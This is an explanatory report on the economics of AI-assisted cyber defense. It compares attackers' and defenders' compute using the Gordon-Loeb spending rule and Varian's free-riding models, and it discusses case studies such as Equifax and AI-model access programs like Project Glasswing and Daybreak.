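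A perfect count of both sides' compute would give the available ratio, but the required ratio could be higher because existing defenses let many attacks succeed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and 40% used two-factor authentication. The paper argues that such companies have escaped harm mainly because skilled attackers are scarce. If AI agents end that scarcity, criminals' revenue will rise faster than security budgets, so the money ratio will fall. This would look like more efficient defense even though more attacks were succeeding.

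The sizes of most of these errors are unknown, so a money ratio of 34 doesn't show whether the required compute ratio is above or below 1.

### The 37% rule

In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb modeled security spending with a breach function, which gives the chance of a breach at each level of spending. They showed that, for two broad families of these functions, a company should never spend more on security than about 37% of its expected loss.

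One of the two families leads to the 37% directly. Let B be the expected loss without any extra security, which is the chance of a breach times the damage it would do. Suppose that spending z reduces the chance of a breach by a factor of e^(−az), where a measures how well security works. The company's total expected cost is

B e^(−az) + z

The company should keep spending until another dollar prevents only a dollar of loss, which happens when aB e^(−az) = 1. Solving for z and dividing by B gives

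z/B = ln(aB) / (aB)

This fraction is largest when aB = e, where it equals 1/e, or about 37%.

Suppose a company expects to lose $1 million to breaches, and its security is just effective enough to justify spending 37% of that, or about $368,000. Breaches would then be 37% as likely as before, so the company would still expect to lose about $368,000. Cutting the chance of a breach to a thousandth of its original level would cost about $2.5 million, more than the company expects to lose if it does nothing. The rule gives the amount worth spending, which here is far less than the cost of stopping nearly every attack.

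A company may also spend little because its security works well. If aB is 100, the company should spend only 4.6% of the expected loss, which removes 99% of the risk. A low budget alone therefore doesn't show whether a company is safe. The model also leaves out what attackers spend, so it can't produce an exchange ratio.

The rule might not hold against many AI agents, because it assumes that the first dollars help the most. In Lohn's blockade model, a company that faces a million different attempts gets almost no protection from its first ten layers, since some attempts are nearly certain to get through. Suppose each layer stops 57% of attempts and costs $40,000, and a breach would cost $1 million. The best choice is then 20 layers, which cost $800,000, or 80% of the expected loss with no defense, and leave a 4.6% chance of a breach.

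A company also normally counts only its own losses when deciding how much to spend on security. If a breach would also hurt its customers, the best amount for society is higher. Similarly, a smart contract's users would want more scanning than a developer who bears only a tenth of the loss would.

### How much of the money buys AI compute?

There seem to be no published data for 2025 or 2026 on what share of either side's spending goes to AI compute. The $213 billion projection covers all security spending. Some payments to people are still growing quickly. Google paid outside researchers more than $17 million for reporting flaws in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024, according to Pesoli and colleagues.

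Their cost model separates the cost of generating reports, which covers tokens and tools such as test machines, from the cost of having people check them. Under their illustrative ranges for the Firefox search, generating the reports could account for 8% to 78% of the combined cost.

If both sides pay the same price for compute, the conversion is simple:

compute ratio = money ratio × (defenders' compute share / attackers' compute share)

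The money ratio here has to compare defenders' spending with attackers' spending. If that ratio is 34, and defenders put 1% of their spending into AI compute while attackers put in 10% of theirs, the compute ratio is 3.4. If the shares are reversed, it is 340.

GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* suggests watching for AI-written code in malware, discussions of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in the jobs that fraud operations offer. These signs could show how quickly criminals are adopting AI, but not how many tokens they use. AI companies could count the tokens used by accounts they ban for hacking, but the count would miss criminals who run open-weight models on their own or stolen computers.

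## Can compute held by thousands of separate owners act as one defense?

The AI compute a bank buys to watch its own network usually does nothing for the hospital down the road. The available ratio, f(1−h)/h, still counts that compute as if it protected both. To get the ratio for a single asset, multiply by a reach factor, g, which is the fraction of all defensive compute that can help protect that asset during an attack:

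ratio at the asset = g × f(1 − h) / h

Suppose hostile agents hold 1% of all compute and everyone else spends 10% of theirs on defense, so the available ratio is 9.9. If 1,000 companies own equal parts of the defensive compute and share none of it, g is 0.1% for each company. If the hostile agents all attack one company, they have about 100 times its defensive compute, even though the defenders together have almost ten times as much as the attackers. The table also gives the largest hostile share that the asset's defense could withstand if the required ratio, R, were 1.

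| Reach factor (g) | Ratio at the asset | Largest tolerable hostile share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.9 | 9.1% |
| 20% | 2.0 | 2.0% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.01% |

For defenses that can't move, the earlier calculation raised R to kM instead. Using that higher R together with a low g would count the same problem twice.

Compute can protect an asset without running there. When Google's fuzzers find a flaw in an open-source library and the maintainers fix it, the fix also protects a water utility that uses the library but has never bought any AI tokens. That utility might have a g of 60% for flaws in shared libraries and 0.1% for flaws in control software that a contractor wrote for it years ago. Its ratio would be 5.9 for the libraries but 0.01 for the control software, and attackers can choose to target the control software.

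### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Whether separate owners do enough depends on how their efforts combine. In the 2004 paper *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian describes three cases using the walls of a city. In the total effort case, everyone works on one wall, and its strength is the sum of their work. In the weakest link case, the wall is only as good as its lowest point. In the best shot case, the city has several walls, and its defense depends only on the highest.

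Let x₁ and x₂ be the efforts of two firms, and let F be the effort that counts, which is their sum, the smaller of the two or the larger of the two. The system holds with probability P(F). Firm i gains vᵢ if it holds and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort, so its expected payoff is

P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

Varian does not give a specific formula for P, so this example uses P = 1 − e^(−F). A large firm gains $8 million if the system holds, a small firm gains $2 million, and each unit of effort costs either firm $1 million.

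When defense depends on total effort, the large firm adds effort until another unit would bring it only $1 million, at ln 8, or 2.08 units. The small firm on its own would stop at ln 2, or 0.69 units. The large firm has already provided more than that, so the small firm does nothing. The result is the same in the best-shot case. With a weakest link, neither firm gains by doing more than the other, so both stop at the small firm's 0.69 units. They could also get stuck at any lower level, including zero.

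| Security depends on | Effort (large firm, small firm) | Chance the system holds | Chance at the best level for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 2.08, 0 | 87.5% | 90% |
| Weakest link | 0.69, 0.69 | 50% | 80% |
| Best shot | 2.08, 0 | 87.5% | 90% |

Free riding does much more harm when many firms benefit equally than when there are two firms and one gets most of the benefit. If 100 firms each gain $8 million, their total effort still stops at 2.08 units, because each firm counts only its own gain. The best total for the group is 6.68 units, which would cut the chance of failure from 12.5% to about 0.1%.

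Varian shows that when security depends on the weakest firm, any number of identical firms can settle on the best level of defense, but a firm with little to gain or high costs limits everyone's protection. In the example, raising both firms from 0.69 units to the best level, 1.61, would cost $1.83 million. The large firm would gain $2.4 million, so it would benefit even if it paid the whole cost. A company may therefore have a selfish reason to pay for its suppliers' security.

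Fixing shared open-source code is close to the best-shot case, since one thorough search and one good patch can serve every copy. Like the 100 firms, most users of the code leave the work to someone else. Sharing attack reports is closer to the total-effort case, since each report adds to what everyone knows, but a company can read the reports without contributing any.

A supplier's network is often the weakest point in its customers' defenses, because an intruder may be able to use the supplier's access to reach them. Slow suppliers can also delay fixes. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* gives the example of Heartbleed, the flaw in OpenSSL. Operators of ordinary web servers could update quickly, but users of industrial control systems and firewall managers had to wait weeks for the manufacturers to rebuild and test their products. Products whose manufacturers had gone out of business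 never received the fix.

### Organizations that fall behind

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, an August 2025 paper by Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, describes "trailing-edge organizations" that run old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. A shortage of skilled attackers has protected these organizations, but Murphy and Stone expect AI to end it by running attacks with little supervision and helping people without technical skills carry them out. They also expect AI to make attackers harder to identify and let them exploit newly announced flaws sooner, so catching up with today's best defenders won't be enough.

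Their main case is the credit reporting company Equifax. In March 2017, Equifax learned of a serious flaw in software it used and finished patching within days, but it missed one application in an old part of its network. Attackers broke in through that application in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice the intrusion. Auditors had told Equifax years earlier to automate its patching and keep an accurate inventory of its systems, but it hadn't done so.

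The WannaCry malware also spread through a flaw that had had a patch for two months before the attack. Murphy and Stone put the losses at more than $4 billion, at least twice the figure Clayton gives for WannaCry and NotPetya together. The attackers received only about $250,000 in ransom.

These cases show that large organizations can leave known flaws unfixed, but both happened in 2017 and neither involved AI. The predicted surge in attacks on trailing organizations is an inference from falling costs. Murphy and Stone also expect defenders to benefit eventually, for example from AI that finds forgotten servers like the one at Equifax. They doubt that trailing organizations will benefit soon, because each must connect its own mix of systems to the new tools, and skilled staff are hard to hire.

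They recommend that each organization give one senior person the authority to approve security changes, measure how long patches take to install, list all its systems, check vendors' security records, and use AI to review code. Governments could pay for security audits at small companies and let people sue companies that lose their data through negligence.

### How much capacity do large and small defenders have?

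The British survey behind the paper's figures on patching also found that only 19% of businesses had given staff any security training in the previous year. That figure covers businesses of all sizes, so it doesn't show how much worse off small ones are. Size alone doesn't guarantee good security, since Equifax had a security executive and an IT department and was still breached.

According to Help Net Security's *NATO’s AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026), NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month with OpenAI's cybersecurity models. At the $0.85 per million tokens that AISI paid for its tests of Opus, that would cost about $255,000 a month. A small utility with $1,000 a month to spend could buy about 1.2 billion tokens at the same price.

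The rogue group of 160 chips described earlier could produce about 39 billion tokens in a month. NATO's peak use is almost eight times that amount, and the utility's is about 3% of it. The two defenders' combined use is still about eight times the rogue group's output, but this doesn't help the utility if NATO's agents never look at its network. The comparison is loose because NATO's total includes the tokens its models read.

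### Managed services and cloud providers

A security firm hired to watch many companies' networks can move analysts and compute to whichever customer is under attack, much as a DDoS mitigation provider moves bandwidth. This raises g for every customer, but the firm first has to connect its tools to each customer's systems.

AI developers now supply models to such firms. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* lists products and services from companies including CrowdStrike, Sophos and SentinelOne. In the managed services, the security firm's trained staff operate the model and the customer receives the results. A small organization can therefore benefit from a strong model without staff who know how to use it. The page is promotional and doesn't report how many attacks the services have stopped.

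Cloud providers can go further by doing some of the patching themselves. When a company rents software that runs on the provider's machines, the provider can install a patch for all its customers at once. Murphy and Stone consider this categorically faster than leaving each customer to patch its own copy. But customers often run their own programs on the provider's machines, and the provider's patches don't fix flaws in those. Moving to a shared provider also means that one mistake can affect many customers, as when a configuration error at Cloudflare took many sites offline.

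### Early access to strong models

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, a program that gives defenders early access to its Claude Mythos model. ITPro's *Anthropic is worried hackers could abuse its Claude Mythos AI model* lists Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Anthropic also gave access to about 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

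Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world’s software, and Anthropic’s mythology*. At those prices, $100 million buys between 0.8 and 4 trillion tokens. Split among 50 members, that is 16 to 80 billion each, less than NATO used in its busiest month.

By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and that Mythos helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. By the same date, maintainers had patched only 6% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported, according to a message on the security mailing-list site Openwall (2026). The share had reached 12% by early November.

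The first group included few organizations in power, water or health care. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including some in those sectors. For most of the new members, a major attack on that member alone could affect more than 100 million people, so small organizations were still largely outside the program. The telecom company BT was the first British firm to join publicly (Hale, 2026, *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*).

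Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. The roughly 200 members were at most about 0.1% of them. Choosing companies whose software many others use makes sense in the best-shot case, because their fixes also protect outsiders. This choice does much less to protect a utility's custom control software.

In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It launched a program that sends models and engineers to defenders of power grids, water systems and transportation, and it began offering free scans to open-source projects.

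OpenAI's Daybreak program had about 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces by September. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support, which the company aims to use within six months. It gives priority to utilities, local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States. Divided equally, the commitment would be worth $500,000 each for 2,000 organizations or $5,000 each for 200,000. OpenAI doesn't explain how it values the subsidized access.

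Other countries were offered access later, mostly through their governments. On September 23, OpenAI extended access to Ukraine, whose national response team had handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025. The EU's cyber agency (ENISA) and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland also have access. A small company in a country without such an arrangement may have to rely on whatever its software suppliers provide.

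The European results show how one well-equipped agency can help many owners. Help Net Security reports that Poland's response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik's network devices. MikroTik released fixes, and the Polish team confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already seen. ENISA and its partner CERT-EU used several companies' models to review 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 of the reported issues and confirmed that 95% were real.

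### Why owners keep their defenses separate

An outside defender needs permission to act on someone else's systems. Daybreak, for example, covers only authorized work. An outsider may notice a flaw in a company's server, but usually has to wait for the company to fix it. Even when a company has agreed in advance to accept help, waiting for approval can use up much of the time available.

Suppose the members of a pool own 30% of all defensive compute and agree that two-thirds of their compute can go to any member under attack. A member's g is then 20%, which gives a ratio of 2 in the opening example. If an intruder needs two hours to reach its goal and getting permission to use the pool's compute takes one hour, the borrowed compute is available for only half the attack, and the average ratio falls to about 1. For a company outside the pool with 0.1% of the defensive compute, the ratio stays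 at 0.01.

Owners also have reasons to keep information to themselves. A defender who searches for flaws may need to see private code, and one who hunts for intruders needs logs that can contain passwords or customer data. A company that admits to a breach may lose business. Murphy and Stone mention a proposal for a national reporting system that would protect companies from some government scrutiny if they reported attacks. Secrecy can also be necessary for a while, as when Anthropic withholds the details of its partners' flaws until most users have installed the fixes.

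The law can make owners care about losses they would otherwise ignore. Varian finds that in the total-effort case, it is enough to make the firm that can improve security at the lowest cost pay for everyone else's losses. That doesn't work in the weakest-link case, because a firm that gets full compensation for a failure has no reason to protect itself and so becomes the weak link. Varian's solution is a negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if its effort falls below a set standard. In the two-firm example, the standard would be 1.61 units of effort each. Murphy and Stone's proposal, which combines a right to sue with a legal minimum for security, follows the same logic.

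Liability can also change what an attacker does. In a version of Varian's model with an attacker, success depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts. If effort costs both sides the same, the side with more at stake wins. Suppose an attacker would gain $5 million from a breach that would cost a company $3 million and its customers $17 million. A company that counts only its own loss has to make its maximum effort, and the attacker keeps attacking. If the company had to compensate its customers, it would have $20 million at stake, so the attacker would give up and the company would need only enough effort to keep it away.

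Owners may also distrust the defending AI. A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and in May Anthropic said that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of models like Mythos. It therefore restricted access, so most defenders could not use their compute to run the strongest model. Several of the products in OpenAI's network also require a person to approve repairs or other actions, which guards against mistakes but slows the response.

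A defending agent with access to many networks would be an attractive target. Suppose 1,000 companies defend themselves separately and each has a 5% chance of being breached in a given year, so about 50 are breached annually. If they gave a shared agent control of their networks, it might stop all those breaches but have a 1% chance each year of falling under an attacker's control. The expected number of breaches would drop to ten a year, but all 1,000 companies would be breached at once, about once a century.
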